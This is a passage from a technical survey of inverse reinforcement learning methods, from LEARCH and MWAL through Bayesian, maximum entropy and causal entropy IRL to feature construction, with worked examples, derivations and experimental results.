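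LEARCH, short for "learning to search", extends maximum margin planning to nonlinear costs. In each round it marks cells on the planner's path for a higher cost and cells on the demonstrated path for a lower one. It then fits a regression model, such as a small neural network, to these marks and adds the model's output to the logarithm of the cost. The learned cost can represent a rule such as "grass is fine unless it is steep" without a hand-designed feature for steep grass.

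### Playing against the worst reward

Matching the demonstrator's feature expectations also stops the learner from doing much better than the demonstrator. Syed and Schapire, in *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning* (2007), set out to remove this upper limit. They treat the problem as a game in which the learner chooses a policy, or a mixture $\psi$ of policies, and an opponent chooses the reward weights that make the learner look worst beside the demonstrator:

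$$v^*=\max_{\psi}\ \min_{w}\ \big[w\cdot\mu(\psi)-w\cdot\mu_E\big]$$

As before, $\mu$ denotes feature expectations. The weights must be non-negative and sum to one, so the designer has to choose features for which more is never worse. For example, a feature should record the absence of collisions rather than their number.

The game's value $v^*$ cannot be negative. By von Neumann's minimax theorem, the value is the same if the opponent chooses the weights first, and for any fixed weights some policy does at least as well as the demonstrator. The value can be positive when the demonstrator is poor. Suppose the demonstrator scores 5 for speed and 4 for safety, and another policy scores 7 and 9. The other policy leads by at least 2 under any permitted weights, so the learner can outperform the demonstrator without knowing the true weights.

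If the true reward favours driving slowly, with a weight of −1 on speed, the same policy does worse than the demonstrator by 2. A designer who is unsure of a feature's sign can include both the feature and its negative. Syed and Schapire show that doing this for every feature forces $v^*$ to zero, so the algorithm goes back to mimicking the demonstrator.

Their algorithm is called MWAL, for multiplicative weights for apprenticeship learning:

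1. Give all features equal weight.
2. Find the best policy for those weights and compute its feature expectations.
3. Multiply each weight by a factor that is smaller the further the policy is ahead of the demonstrator on that feature, then rescale the weights to add up to one.
4. After $T$ rounds, return an equal mixture of the $T$ policies.

The weights therefore shift towards features on which the learner lags behind the expert. With enough rounds and demonstrations, the mixture's value is at least $V(\pi_E)+v^*-\varepsilon$ with high probability. The required number of rounds grows with $\ln k$ for $k$ features, so going from 64 features to 128 increases it by only a sixth. For Abbeel and Ng's method, it grows with $k\ln k$.

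Syed and Schapire compared MWAL with Abbeel and Ng's projection algorithm in a driving simulator that had features for speed, avoiding collisions and staying on the road.

| Demonstrator | Policy | Speed | Collisions per second | Off-road events per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast, indifferent to collisions | Demonstrator | Fast | 1.1 | 0 |
| | Projection | Fast | 1.1 | 0 |
| | MWAL | Fast | 0.5 | 0 |
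| Slow, hits cars and leaves the road | Demonstrator | Slow | 2.23 | 8.0 |
| | Projection | Slow | 2.23 | 8.0 |
| | MWAL | Medium | 0 | 0 |
| None | MWAL | Medium | 0 | 0 |

With the bad demonstrator, MWAL scored the same on every measure as it did with no demonstrations. Its improvement over that demonstrator came from the signs of the features, which the designers had supplied. Its final weights are a poor estimate of what the demonstrator wanted, because the algorithm sets them to emphasise the features on which the learner does worst relative to the demonstrator. MWAL's useful output is a policy for the training environment.

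### Matching the demonstrator's actions

Neu and Szepesvári (2012), in *Apprenticeship Learning using Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Gradient Methods*, a paper they first presented in 2007, combine behavioural cloning with a planner. They measure error as cloning does, by comparing action probabilities in the states that the demonstrator visits:

$$J(\theta)=\sum_{s,a}\mu_E(s)\big(\pi_\theta(a\mid s)-\pi_E(a\mid s)\big)^2$$

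In this formula $\mu_E(s)$ is how often the demonstrator visits state $s$. The learner adjusts the reward parameters $\theta$, however, and obtains its policy by solving the decision process. If $Q^*_\theta(s,a)$ is the value of taking action $a$ in state $s$ and acting optimally afterwards, the policy is

$$\pi_\theta(a\mid s)=\frac{e^{\beta Q^*_\theta(s,a)}}{\sum_b e^{\beta Q^*_\theta(s,b)}}$$

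This softmax, or Boltzmann, rule makes better actions more probable. With a large $\beta$ the agent almost always chooses the best action, and with $\beta=0$ it chooses uniformly at random.

In each round, the learner solves the decision process for the current reward, computes the derivative of $J$ with respect to each parameter, and moves the parameters to reduce $J$. For a linear reward, the derivative of $Q^*_\theta(s,a)$ with respect to one weight is the discounted total of the corresponding feature from taking $a$ in $s$ and then following the optimal policy. The learner can compute this total by treating the feature as a reward. In the two-state world of the previous section, where the demonstrator moves from A to B and stays there, this process raises the reward of B and lowers that of A.

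Many parameter settings produce nearly the same policy, which can slow ordinary gradient descent. Neu and Szepesvári therefore also tried natural gradients, which measure a step by how much the policy changes. The method returns a single reward, which can depend on the starting point because $J$ can have several local minima.

In 10-by-10 gridworlds with five features and ten demonstrations, the plain gradient had an average error of 0.0011, the natural gradient 0.0051 and Abbeel and Ng's max-margin algorithm 0.0473. When Neu and Szepesvári replaced the features with random linear combinations of them, the natural gradient's error was zero to the precision reported, while max-margin's rose to 0.0702. Adding noise to the features raised the natural gradient's error to 0.0163 and max-margin's to 0.2473. Max-margin is sensitive to changes in the features because its guarantee bounds the distance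 between feature expectations in the units the designer chose. If the true reward gives a lot of weight to a feature recorded in small units, a small mismatch in that feature can cause a large loss of reward.

The error measure favours policy matching, which minimises it directly, and gives little weight to rarely visited states. A second experiment partly addresses this objection. On a simulated 4-by-4 lake, where a sailor must find the quickest route in changing winds, the natural gradient chose the wrong action in fewer states than max-margin did. But the natural gradient did badly in Choi and Kim's larger gridworlds, losing 8.97 in value with 144 features, compared with 0.67 for the plain gradient.

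Policy matching imitates a poor demonstrator's mistakes as far as the reward features allow. It also solves a decision process in every round, which Neu and Szepesvári call a significant barrier to using it.

### A probability for every reward

Ramachandran and Amir, in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2007), introduced the Bayesian approach to IRL, which updates a prior $P(R)$ over rewards on the demonstrations. Their model of the demonstrator uses the same softmax rule, so the probability of demonstrations $D$ under reward $R$ is

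$$P(D\mid R)=\prod_{(s,a)\in D}\frac{e^{\beta Q^*(s,a;R)}}{\sum_b e^{\beta Q^*(s,b;R)}}$$

Bayes' theorem then gives the posterior, $P(R\mid D)\propto P(D\mid R)\,P(R)$. The parameter $\beta$ now represents confidence in the demonstrator's skill. (Ramachandran and Amir fold the denominator into a constant, though it depends on $R$. Choi and Kim write it out as above.)

Suppose the two-state world has three candidate rewards, each with a prior probability of one third, with $\gamma=0.9$ and $\beta=1$. The demonstrator moves when in A and stays when in B. If the reward is 1 in B and 0 in A, moving from A has the value $0+0.9\times10=9$, and staying one more step before moving has the value $0+0.9\times9=8.1$. The softmax rule therefore gives moving a probability of $1/(1+e^{-0.9})=0.711$. Staying in B has the same probability.

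| Candidate | Reward in A | Reward in B | Probability of the two choices | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B is good | 0 | 1 | 0.711² = 0.505 | 60% |
| A is good | 1 | 0 | 0.289² = 0.084 | 10% |
| Neither matters | 0 | 0 | 0.5² = 0.250 | 30% |

Each posterior is the candidate's probability divided by the column's total, 0.839. After ten choices, all for B, the first candidate's posterior is 97%. The zero reward remains possible, but it makes such consistent behaviour unlikely.

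Real problems have too many rewards to list, so Ramachandran and Amir draw samples with an algorithm called PolicyWalk, a form of Markov chain Monte Carlo. It walks over a grid of reward vectors:

1. Pick a random reward and compute its optimal policy.
2. Pick a neighbouring reward at random, and check whether the current policy is still optimal under it.
3. If it isn't, update the policy, which usually takes only a few steps because the two rewards are so similar.
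4. Move to the new reward if its posterior probability is higher. If it is lower, move with a probability equal to the ratio of the two.
5. Repeat from step 2. The rewards along the walk serve as samples.

With a uniform prior and $N$ states, they prove that the walk needs on the order of $N^2\log(1/\varepsilon)$ steps to come within $\varepsilon$ of the posterior. The proof requires rewards no larger than about $1/N$. They argue that this is harmless because rescaling a reward leaves its best policy unchanged. But with $\beta$ fixed, shrinking the rewards makes all actions almost equally likely, so when $N$ is large, the bound covers a case in which each choice carries little information about the reward.

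Their experiments used random decision processes with 10 to 1,000 states and two imperfect demonstrators. One was a reinforcement learner that they stopped before it converged, and the other planned only a limited number of steps ahead. Bayesian IRL estimated the true reward more accurately and had a lower policy loss than Ng and Russell's algorithm, which was a weak baseline for this test because it assumes an optimal demonstrator. In simulated adventure games, a prior that linked the rewards of similar states gave better estimates than priors that treated each state separately.

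### The average reward and the most probable one

To choose a single policy for a robot from the posterior over rewards, Ramachandran and Amir recommend averaging the rewards and planning for the average. The value of any fixed policy is linear in the reward, so its average value over the posterior equals its value under the average reward. The best policy for the average reward therefore has the lowest expected value loss, provided the posterior is right.

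The most probable reward (the maximum a posteriori, or MAP, estimate) can lead the learner to a different state than the average reward does. Suppose a road opens from A and B to a third state, C, which was closed during the demonstrations. The first two candidates in the table give C a reward of 0, and the third gives it 4. A learner using the most probable reward goes to B. The average rewards are 0.1 for A, 0.6 for B and 1.2 for C, so a learner using the average goes to C. There is a 70% chance that C is worthless, but a 30% chance that it offers a much larger gain. No demonstration bears on C's value, so the choice of C depends on the prior and would be a bad one if the prior were wrong.

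Choi and Kim argue for using the most probable reward instead of the posterior average. Their example is a chain of five states with true rewards of 0.1, 0, 0, 0 and 1. One action moves right with probability 0.6 and left otherwise, and the other always returns to the first state. The first action is optimal in every state. Even with a prior centred on the true rewards, the posterior average favours the wrong action in the first state, while the most probable reward gives the right policy. This happens because the softmax rule leaves some probability on rewards that conflict with the demonstrations, and these shift the average. The example is consistent with Ramachandran and Amir's result, which concerns the loss averaged over all rewards in the posterior, not the loss under one true reward.

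On a simulated racetrack, a fast demonstrator reached the goal in 20.4 steps on average. The policy for the most probable reward (the MAP estimate) took 24.8 steps, and the policy for the posterior mean reward took 33.0. Choi and Kim say the MAP estimate was also consistently better in their gridworlds, but their results support this only for the Gaussian prior from which they drew the true weights. With a uniform prior, the MAP weights were further from the true weights than the posterior mean was in every comparison. On a 32-by-32 grid with 64 features, that prior led to a loss in value of 1.63 for the MAP estimate and 0.35 for the posterior mean.

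They also show that several earlier methods amount to finding a MAP estimate. For example, the squared penalty on weights in maximum margin planning acts as a Gaussian prior. Ramachandran and Amir had already shown that Ng and Russell's penalty on absolute rewards corresponds to a Laplace prior. These methods therefore assume that some rewards are more likely than others, even though their designers did not present these assumptions as priors. Several of these methods later failed in a comparison on blackjack.

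A wrong $\beta$ can distort the posterior as much as a wrong prior. Suppose the demonstrator in the two-state world makes ten choices that favour B and one slip. With $\beta=1$, the posterior probability that B is good is 95%. With $\beta=10$, a slip is so improbable under that reward that the probability falls to 20%, and "neither matters" becomes the most probable explanation. Later work on imperfect demonstrators examines such errors more generally.

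### Bayesian methods for larger problems

PolicyWalk must compute the optimal values for every reward it visits. This is quick in a small grid, but a deep reinforcement learning run can take hours, and the sampler may need thousands of runs. Michini and How, in *Bayesian Nonparametric Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, tried to shrink the search by dividing the demonstrations into groups that simpler rewards could explain.

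Chan and van der Schaar (2021), in *Scalable Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, dropped sampling in favour of variational inference, which fits a simple distribution to the posterior by optimisation. Their method, AVRIL (approximate variational reward imitation learning), trains two neural networks together. One outputs a mean and variance for the reward, which define a distribution $q$, and the other outputs action values $Q$. For each pair of successive steps in the demonstrations, training maximises

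$$\log\frac{e^{\beta Q(s,a)}}{\sum_b e^{\beta Q(s,b)}}-D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q(R)\,\|\,p(R)\big)+\lambda\log q\big(Q(s,a)-\gamma Q(s',a')\big)$$

The first term alone is behavioural cloning. The second penalises differences between the reward distribution and the prior $p$. The third ties the networks together through $Q(s,a)-\gamma Q(s',a')$, the reward that the action values imply. AVRIL needs neither a model of the dynamics nor interaction with the environment, and it never solves a decision process in an inner loop.

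This makes AVRIL usable on hospital records, where trying out policies on patients would be unethical. Chan and van der Schaar trained it on intensive-care decisions about ventilation and antibiotics. It predicted doctors' held-out decisions more accurately than five imitation methods. When they retrained a policy on the learned reward, it did slightly worse than AVRIL's own policy. Matching doctors' decisions does not show that the reward is right, and the retraining used the same data, so it did not test whether the reward transfers.

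AVRIL is fast but underestimates its uncertainty. It learns only one set of action values, so the reward distribution has to fit that single set and comes out too narrow. *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) tested this on a gridworld with nine unknown rewards and found that the true rewards of the goal and the obstacle were extremely unlikely under AVRIL's posterior. The paper's own sampler, ValueWalk, agreed with PolicyWalk on all nine. *Approximated Variational Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Model Alignment* (2024), which adapts AVRIL to language models, identifies another problem with AVRIL, that the reward keeps changing while the action values are still adjusting to it.

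ValueWalk saves time by sampling optimal action values first and deriving the reward from them:

$$R(s,a)=Q^*(s,a)-\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s'}\Big[\max_{a'}Q^*(s',a')\Big]$$

Computing a reward from its optimal action values takes one step, whereas computing those values from the reward requires solving the decision process. Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues (2026), in *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, combine this shortcut with variational inference in a method called QVIRL. Its network outputs a mean and a spread for each optimal action value, and an embedding that determines how strongly any two values are correlated. The correlations matter because an error in one state's value carries over to the states that lead to it. The formula for the reward contains a maximum over uncertain action values, which has no exact Gaussian form, so QVIRL approximates it by combining the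 actions two at a time.

Bajgar and colleagues report strong results in gridworlds, a lunar lander, a motorway simulator and two Atari games, and describe QVIRL as the first Bayesian IRL method to learn from raw pixels. Because QVIRL keeps track of uncertainty about action values, it can also be used to choose the starting states from which further demonstrations would be most informative. But training shapes the posterior only in states covered by the data, and uncertainty estimates are especially useful in states the demonstrator never visited. Bajgar and colleagues therefore recommend adding trajectories from the learner or from non-experts.

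## Maximum entropy methods, 2008 to 2011

Suppose a driver can reach work by three routes, with 0, 5 and 10 miles of motorway, and her recorded trips average 7 motorway miles. If motorway miles are the only feature, many distributions over the routes match that average. One puts 70% of trips on the 10-mile route and 30% on the 0-mile route. Another puts 60% on the 5-mile route and 40% on the 10-mile route. Abbeel and Ng's guarantee covers both and gives no reason to prefer either, although each assigns zero probability to a route the driver may well use.

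*Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008) chooses between such distributions using a principle that Jaynes put forward in 1957. The principle is to pick the distribution with the highest entropy, meaning the most uncertain outcomes, among those that fit the known facts. In this example, it gives the three routes probabilities of about 15%, 29% and 55%. Any other matching distribution would favour some routes in ways that the average doesn't support.

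### From entropy to a reward

Let $f_\tau$ be the feature totals along a trajectory $\tau$, and let $\tilde f$ be their average over the demonstrations. The problem is to find the distribution $p$ that solves

$$\max_p\ -\sum_\tau p(\tau)\log p(\tau)\quad\text{subject to}\quad\sum_\tau p(\tau)f_\tau=\tilde f,\qquad\sum_\tau p(\tau)=1$$

Attach a multiplier to each constraint, writing $\theta$ for those on the features and $\eta$ for the one on the total probability. Setting the derivative with respect to $p(\tau)$ to zero gives $-\log p(\tau)-1+\theta\cdot f_\tau+\eta=0$, and therefore

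$$p(\tau)=\frac{e^{\theta\cdot f_\tau}}{Z(\theta)},\qquad Z(\theta)=\sum_\tau e^{\theta\cdot f_\tau}$$

The multipliers $\theta$ now act as reward weights. Trajectories with equal reward are equally likely, and each extra unit of reward makes a trajectory $e\approx2.72$ times as likely. This form holds when the dynamics are deterministic, so that the actions determine the trajectory.

The weights that satisfy the feature constraint are also those that make the demonstrations most probable. The average log-likelihood and its gradient are

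$$L(\theta)=\theta\cdot\tilde f-\log Z(\theta),\qquad\nabla L(\theta)=\tilde f-\sum_\tau p(\tau)f_\tau$$

The gradient is the demonstrated features minus the expected features under the model. In the commuting example, a weight of zero makes the three routes equally likely, so the expected motorway distance is 5 miles. The gradient is $7-5=2$, and the weight rises to about 0.128 per mile, where the expected distance reaches 7 miles. With deterministic dynamics, every local maximum of the likelihood is a global maximum, so the starting weights don't affect the fit.

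Listing every trajectory is impossible in a large world, because their number grows exponentially with their length. Ziebart and colleagues compute the expected features with a dynamic program instead:

1. Set $Z_s=1$ for every state.
2. Working backwards for $N$ steps, compute $Z_{s,a}=e^{R(s)}\sum_{s'}T(s'\mid s,a)Z_{s'}$ for each action, then $Z_s=\sum_a Z_{s,a}$.
3. Give each action the probability $Z_{s,a}/Z_s$.
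4. Working forwards from the starting states, use these probabilities and the dynamics to compute how often the agent visits each state at each step.
5. Add up the visits, multiply them by the features, and subtract the result from $\tilde f$ to get the gradient.

$Z_s$ adds up the exponentiated rewards of all the ways to continue from $s$, so an action is likely if it leads to many high-reward continuations. Each gradient step takes about as much work as solving the decision process once. Later researchers replaced the weighted sum of features with a neural network and trained it with the same difference between the expert's state visits and those the model expects.

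### Taxi routes in Pittsburgh

The Bayesian and policy-matching methods of 2007 also used exponentials, but applied them to one action at a time, which changes the probabilities when routes branch. Suppose three equally good routes lead from A to B, and two of them share their first stretch. A model that assigns probabilities one action at a time gives each first stretch 50%, so the separate route gets 50% and the other two get 25% each. The maximum entropy model gives each route a third. Ziebart and colleagues call the first pattern label bias, a term from sequence labelling research, and note that it can make the best behaviour less probable than a worse one.

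Equal shares are sometimes less realistic, though. If the two overlapping routes differ only in which side of a car park they pass, many drivers would think of them as one route, and a 50–50 split would describe those drivers' choices better.

Ziebart and colleagues tested the model on location data from 25 taxi drivers, who covered more than 100,000 miles around Pittsburgh in 12 weeks. They represented the road network as over 300,000 states, one per road segment, with 900,000 possible transitions. They split the data into about 13,000 trips, discarded some 30% as too short, too circular or too noisy, then trained on a fifth of the rest and tested on the remaining 7,403. The 22 features described road type, speed, number of lanes and turns.

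Each model received a trip's start and destination and predicted the route.

| Model | Route distance matched | Trips matched for at least 90% of their distance | Average log-probability of the driver's route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fastest route | 72.38% | 43.12% | – |
| Maximum margin planning | 75.29% | 46.56% | – |
| Action by action, most likely route | 77.30% | 50.37% | −7.91 |
| Action by action, cheapest route under learned costs | 77.74% | 50.75% | – |
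| Maximum entropy | 78.79% | 52.98% | −6.85 |

All the improvements were statistically significant, but most of the gain over the fastest route came from learning the costs, whichever model was used. Replacing the action-by-action model with the maximum entropy model added only about one percentage point to the distance matched. It improved the probabilities more. The difference in the last column means that a typical route was nearly three times as likely under the maximum entropy model as under the action-by-action model. Ziebart and colleagues also combined these probabilities with Bayes' theorem to guess a driver's destination from the first part of a trip.

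The study is a limited test of generalisation to new starting points and destinations. Ziebart and colleagues assumed that drivers weigh roads in the same way wherever they are going, so they used one set of weights for every destination. The learned costs included a fixed penalty of 1.4 seconds per road segment, which discourages routes made of many short streets. But the models had to be given the destination, and they were trained and tested on the same road network.

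### When the outcome depends on chance

Turns at a junction have predictable results, but many actions do not. For uncertain dynamics, Ziebart and colleagues assumed that the randomness has little effect on behaviour and arrived at an approximation:

$$p(\tau)\approx\frac{e^{\theta\cdot f_\tau}}{Z(\theta)}\prod_t T(s_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t)$$

This multiplies each trajectory's exponentiated reward by the probability of its chance outcomes. Suppose a safe action pays 1, and a gamble pays 3 or −3 with equal chance. The gamble's average payoff is 0, so an optimal agent always plays safe. With a reward equal to the payoff, the formula gives the safe action a weight of $e^1=2.72$ and the gamble a weight of

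$$\tfrac12e^{3}+\tfrac12e^{-3}=10.07$$

The probability of gambling is therefore $10.07/(10.07+2.72)$, or 79%. The exponential gives a win of 3 a weight of 20.1 but never gives a loss a negative weight, so a large possible win outweighs an equally large possible loss.

The distribution also gets the coin's odds wrong. Among trajectories that include the gamble, it puts 99.8% of the probability on wins, even though the true chance of winning is half. No policy could produce trajectories in these proportions, because an agent that chooses to gamble can't control the outcome. A later diagnostic test confirmed that this fault can spoil the learned reward in practice.

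### Maximum causal entropy

Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey (2010), in *Modeling Interaction via the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy*, repaired the fault by measuring only the uncertainty in the agent's choices:

$$H(A\,\|\,S)=\mathbb{E}\Big[-\sum_t\log\pi_t(a_t\mid s_t)\Big]$$

The word "causal" means that each action may depend on what has happened so far but not on later states. Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, show that the entropy of whole trajectories is the causal entropy plus the entropy of the environment's transitions. Maximising the total would therefore favour actions with unpredictable results, regardless of what the agent wanted. *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018) calls the transition term "bonus entropy". This term is zero in deterministic environments, so maximum entropy and maximum causal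 entropy methods agree there.

The policy that maximises causal entropy while matching the features has a recursive form. With a discount factor included, it is

$$Q(s,a)=R(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}T(s'\mid s,a)V(s'),\qquad V(s)=\log\sum_a e^{Q(s,a)},\qquad\pi(a\mid s)=e^{Q(s,a)-V(s)}$$

For a task of fixed length, the recursion starts at the last step and works backwards, computing separate values for each step. Replacing the log of summed exponentials with a plain maximum turns it into value iteration, the standard way to find an optimal policy. The gradient for learning the weights is again the demonstrated features minus the expected ones.

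The model now averages over chance outcomes before taking any exponential. The gamble has an expected reward of 0 and a weight of $e^0=1$, against 2.72 for the safe action, so its probability is $1/3.72$, or 27%. The gamble keeps some probability because the model assumes an imperfect demonstrator, but better actions are always more likely.

This resembles the softmax rule of Bayesian IRL, but the Bayesian rule values an action as if the demonstrator would behave optimally from the next step on, while the causal model values it as if the demonstrator would keep randomising. In the three-route example, the shared first stretch leads to two good continuations, which add $\log 2$ to its value in the causal model. That stretch therefore has a probability of two-thirds, and each route again has a probability of one-third.

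Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey also prove that the causal entropy policy minimises the worst-case loss, measured by the log-probability of the actions, when predicting each action from the past with knowledge of only the dynamics and the feature averages. The worst case is the demonstrator behaviour that gives the largest loss while still matching those dynamics and averages.

Their helicopter experiment tested the method on imperfect demonstrations. They took a controller designed for hovering in a simulator with random disturbances, added noise to its actions, and recorded five trajectories of 100 steps. Maximum margin planning did badly because no cost function makes such unsteady flying optimal. The best controller for the causal entropy cost flew better than the demonstrations under the true cost. They prove that it can never do worse than the demonstrations when the dynamics are linear and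 the costs quadratic, as they are here. But the demonstrator's errors were random, as the model assumes, so a pilot with a consistent bad habit would be a harder test.

The causal principle is still used. *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Mean-Field Games with Average Reward* (2026) applies it to large populations of interacting agents.

### What the published algorithm computes

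A second problem with the 2008 model is that its published dynamic program does not always compute the model's expected features, as Snoswell, Singh and Ye (2021) proved in *Revisiting Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Ziebart confirmed to them that the program is approximate, and most implementations available online follow it.

The proof that the published algorithm doesn't match the 2008 model uses a world in which every action leads to every state with equal probability. The algorithm computes equal visit counts for all states, whatever the reward, while the 2008 model puts more probability on trajectories that reach high-reward states. The algorithm's answer is nevertheless the realistic one here, because the agent's actions don't affect where it goes. The mismatch arises because the algorithm combines action probabilities from one model of chance with visit counts from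 another.

The gamble shows how this can distort a learned reward. Suppose payoff is the only feature and the demonstrator follows the causal model with a true weight of 1, so it plays safe 73% of the time and earns 0.73 on average. Causal entropy IRL recovers the weight of 1. The 2008 model, fitted exactly, gives a weight of only 0.05, because it overestimates the gamble's chance of winning and so can match the average payoff with a small weight.

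The published algorithm doesn't converge. It takes its action probabilities from the 2008 formula and then applies the true odds, so the probability of playing safe doesn't exceed 51% at any weight. The expected payoff therefore can't reach 0.73, the gradient stays positive, and the weight grows without limit. Planning with any of these positive weights would still lead to the safe action. With several features, though, the distortion can differ between features and change which policy is best.

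Snoswell and colleagues wrote an exact algorithm and compared it with two published versions, one from the 2008 paper and one from a revised 2010 manuscript that is separate from the causal entropy work. They tested all three on a simulated frozen lake with 16 squares, where the agent often slips in an unintended direction. Each method learned from 50 demonstrations, and they repeated the experiment 50 times. They scored the methods by inverse learning error, which they credit to Choi and Kim and which here is the value loss summed over all states.

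| Algorithm | Inverse learning error | Log-likelihood of the demonstrations |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | 55.2 ± 18.3 | −133 |
| Published in 2008 | 634.0 ± 0.0 | −336 |
| Revised in 2010 | 596.7 ± 3.9 | −365 |

The exact algorithm cut the error more than tenfold but did not remove it. Even the optimal policy reaches the goal in only about 82% of attempts on this lake. When Snoswell and colleagues removed the failed attempts from the demonstrations, the exact algorithm's error fell to zero. As the gamble suggests, this may be because the 2008 model assumes agents will be lucky, and removing failures makes the data fit that assumption. The comparison did not include maximum causal entropy, which would have shown how much of the remaining error came from the model itself.

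A second test used taxi data from Porto, with 13,551 training trips and 5,808 test trips on a network of 292,604 road segments. The exact algorithm predicted routes best. The 2008 algorithm matched only about a tenth as much of the distance as simply choosing the shortest route did. Random transitions can't explain this poor performance, because the road network was deterministic. It is also hard to reconcile with the Pittsburgh result. The difference may be because in Pittsburgh, Ziebart and colleagues considered only a fixed set of reasonably good routes, which excluded the wandering routes that the general algorithm allows.

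### Learning the reward without known dynamics

All these algorithms need the transition probabilities. Boularias, Kober and Peters (2011), in *Relative Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, replaced them with sampled trajectories. Instead of maximising entropy, they look for the distribution closest to $q$, the distribution that some baseline policy would produce:

$$\min_p\ \sum_\tau p(\tau)\log\frac{p(\tau)}{q(\tau)}$$

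Boularias and colleagues minimise the relative entropy, or Kullback–Leibler divergence, and require the features to match only within a tolerance set from the number of demonstrations. The solution is $p(\tau)=q(\tau)e^{\theta\cdot f_\tau}/Z(\theta)$. Snoswell and colleagues later showed that the 2008 model solves the same problem when $q$ contains only the dynamics. For trajectories of equal length, this is equivalent to using a baseline policy that acts uniformly at random.

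To estimate the expected features, the learner runs any convenient policy $\pi$ in the environment and reweights the trajectories it collects:

$$\mathbb{E}_p[f]\approx\frac{\sum_\tau w_\tau f_\tau}{\sum_\tau w_\tau},\qquad w_\tau=\frac{U(\tau)}{\pi(\tau)}\,e^{\theta\cdot f_\tau}$$

Here $U(\tau)$ and $\pi(\tau)$ are the probabilities of the trajectory's actions under the baseline and sampling policies. This technique is called importance sampling. The transition probabilities cancel because they appear in both the target and sampling distributions, so the learner doesn't need them. The learner can also reuse the same trajectories for every gradient step, without solving a decision process between steps.

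Boularias and colleagues compared the method with a version of maximum entropy IRL that used dynamics estimated from samples. On a simulated racetrack with 5,100 states, both methods learned nearly optimal behaviour from ten demonstrations. Estimating the dynamics was easy there, because the learner knew which states could follow each action and races always began on the same line.

On a 50-by-50 grid with random starting points, the estimated dynamics were poor. Maximum entropy IRL did not learn a high reward for the goal, and its policy earned an average reward of zero. Relative entropy IRL learned a reward close to the true one from ten demonstrations and only ten other sampled trajectories. In both tests, Boularias and colleagues used the true dynamics to turn the learned rewards into policies. This measures the quality of the rewards separately from policy learning, but a user without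 a model of the dynamics would still have to train a policy by trial and error.

Another experiment used the children's game of swinging a ball on a string into a cup, with ten recorded human movements as demonstrations and 290 features. With 1,000 sampled trajectories, the learned reward led to a 100% success rate in simulation. One feature recorded whether the ball was in the cup, and each policy search began from a slightly altered human movement, both of which made the task easier.

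Relative entropy IRL has the same fault with chance outcomes. With a uniform baseline, it also gives the gamble a probability of 79%, because it exponentiates the reward of the outcome that occurred. Sampling is a further problem in long tasks, because random behaviour may almost never produce a good trajectory, and one or two lucky samples can determine the whole estimate through their exponential weights.

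### What the methods recover

Maximum causal entropy IRL returns a single stochastic policy that matches the demonstrator's features, whereas Abbeel and Ng's algorithm may need a mixture of policies. Abbeel and Ng's performance guarantee also applies to this policy, with the same restriction to the original dynamics and starting points. Critics have since argued that the objective overfits the reward to the states in the demonstrations.

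The method also returns a reward, which a user can maximise instead of running the stochastic policy. Whether the maximum entropy solution is unique depends on the features, although Snoswell and colleagues describe it as unique. If every possible trajectory has the same total of some feature, that feature's weight cancels out of the probabilities and could be anything. If the reward can be chosen freely for each transition, potential shaping also leaves the causal entropy policy unchanged, so the demonstrations can't distinguish the shaped reward from the original.

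The scale of the inferred reward depends on how random the model assumes behaviour to be. If a driver takes route A on 80% of trips and route B on 20%, the inferred reward for A is higher by $\log(0.8/0.2)=1.39$. If the driver is actually twice as noisy as the model assumes, the same choices imply a difference of 2.77. If the driver always takes A, no finite difference fits, because none gives A a probability of 1. When the discount factor is below 1 and the overall noise level is the only error, rescaling the reward corrects it and leaves the best policy unchanged.

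A wrong assumption about the kind of randomness can do more damage. Suppose a demonstrator takes the gamble 79% of the time. The 2008 model explains this with a weight of 1 on the payoff. The causal model fits a weight of −1.3, which implies that the demonstrator dislikes money. An agent trained on the first reward would play safe, while one trained on the second would always gamble.

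## Nonlinear rewards and the first comparisons, 2010 to 2015

Most of the methods so far treat the reward as a weighted sum of features that a designer supplies. This fails when the demonstrator cares about a combination of features. Suppose a driver's reward is 1 for driving fast with no police nearby, −1 for driving fast near police and 0 for driving slowly. Police are nearby 20% of the time, whatever she does, so she drives fast the other 80%. The designer supplies two features, "fast" and "police nearby", each equal to 0 or 1.

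In any weighted sum of these two features, driving fast adds the same amount whether or not police are nearby. A maximum entropy model can still match both feature averages by driving fast 80% of the time everywhere. It gives "fast" a positive weight, so the best policy for that reward always drives fast, even when police are nearby. On the original road, this policy collects $0.8-0.2=0.6$ per step, while the driver collects 0.8. On a road where police are nearby 60% of the time, it collects −0.2, while the driver would collect 0.4. More demonstrations would not help, because no pair of weights can represent the driver's preferences.

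A third feature, "fast and police nearby", solves the problem if it has a weight of −2 and "fast" has a weight of 1. But the designer has to think of it. With 31 yes-or-no features, there are $3^{31}$, or about 600 trillion, possible combinations, because each combination can require, forbid or ignore each feature.

### Building features from components

Levine, Popović and Koltun (2010), in *Feature Construction for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, automated the search for combinations. Their algorithm, FIRL, starts from a large collection of simple component features, many of them irrelevant, and alternates between two steps:

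1. Find a reward that makes the demonstrated actions optimal and is as close as possible to a weighted sum of the current features.
2. Fit a regression tree to that reward. The tree sorts states into groups with similar rewards by asking yes-or-no questions about the components, and each group becomes a new feature.

A group might be "fast and police nearby", the missing feature in the example. FIRL returns both the reward and the features, so a user can compute them in a new environment and train a policy there.

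Levine and colleagues compared FIRL on a simulated motorway with Abbeel and Ng's algorithm, maximum margin planning, and a boosted version of maximum margin planning that builds extra features with classifiers. One demonstrator drove fast but avoided speeding in the right lane. The table shows how often each learned policy chose a different action from the demonstrator's, how far its feature expectations were from the demonstrator's, and its average speed.

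| Policy | Different action | Feature distance | Average speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrator | 0% | 0 | 2.410 |
| FIRL | 22.9% | 0.025 | 2.314 |
| Boosted margin planning, starting from one speed feature | 24.1% | 0.088 | 2.410 |
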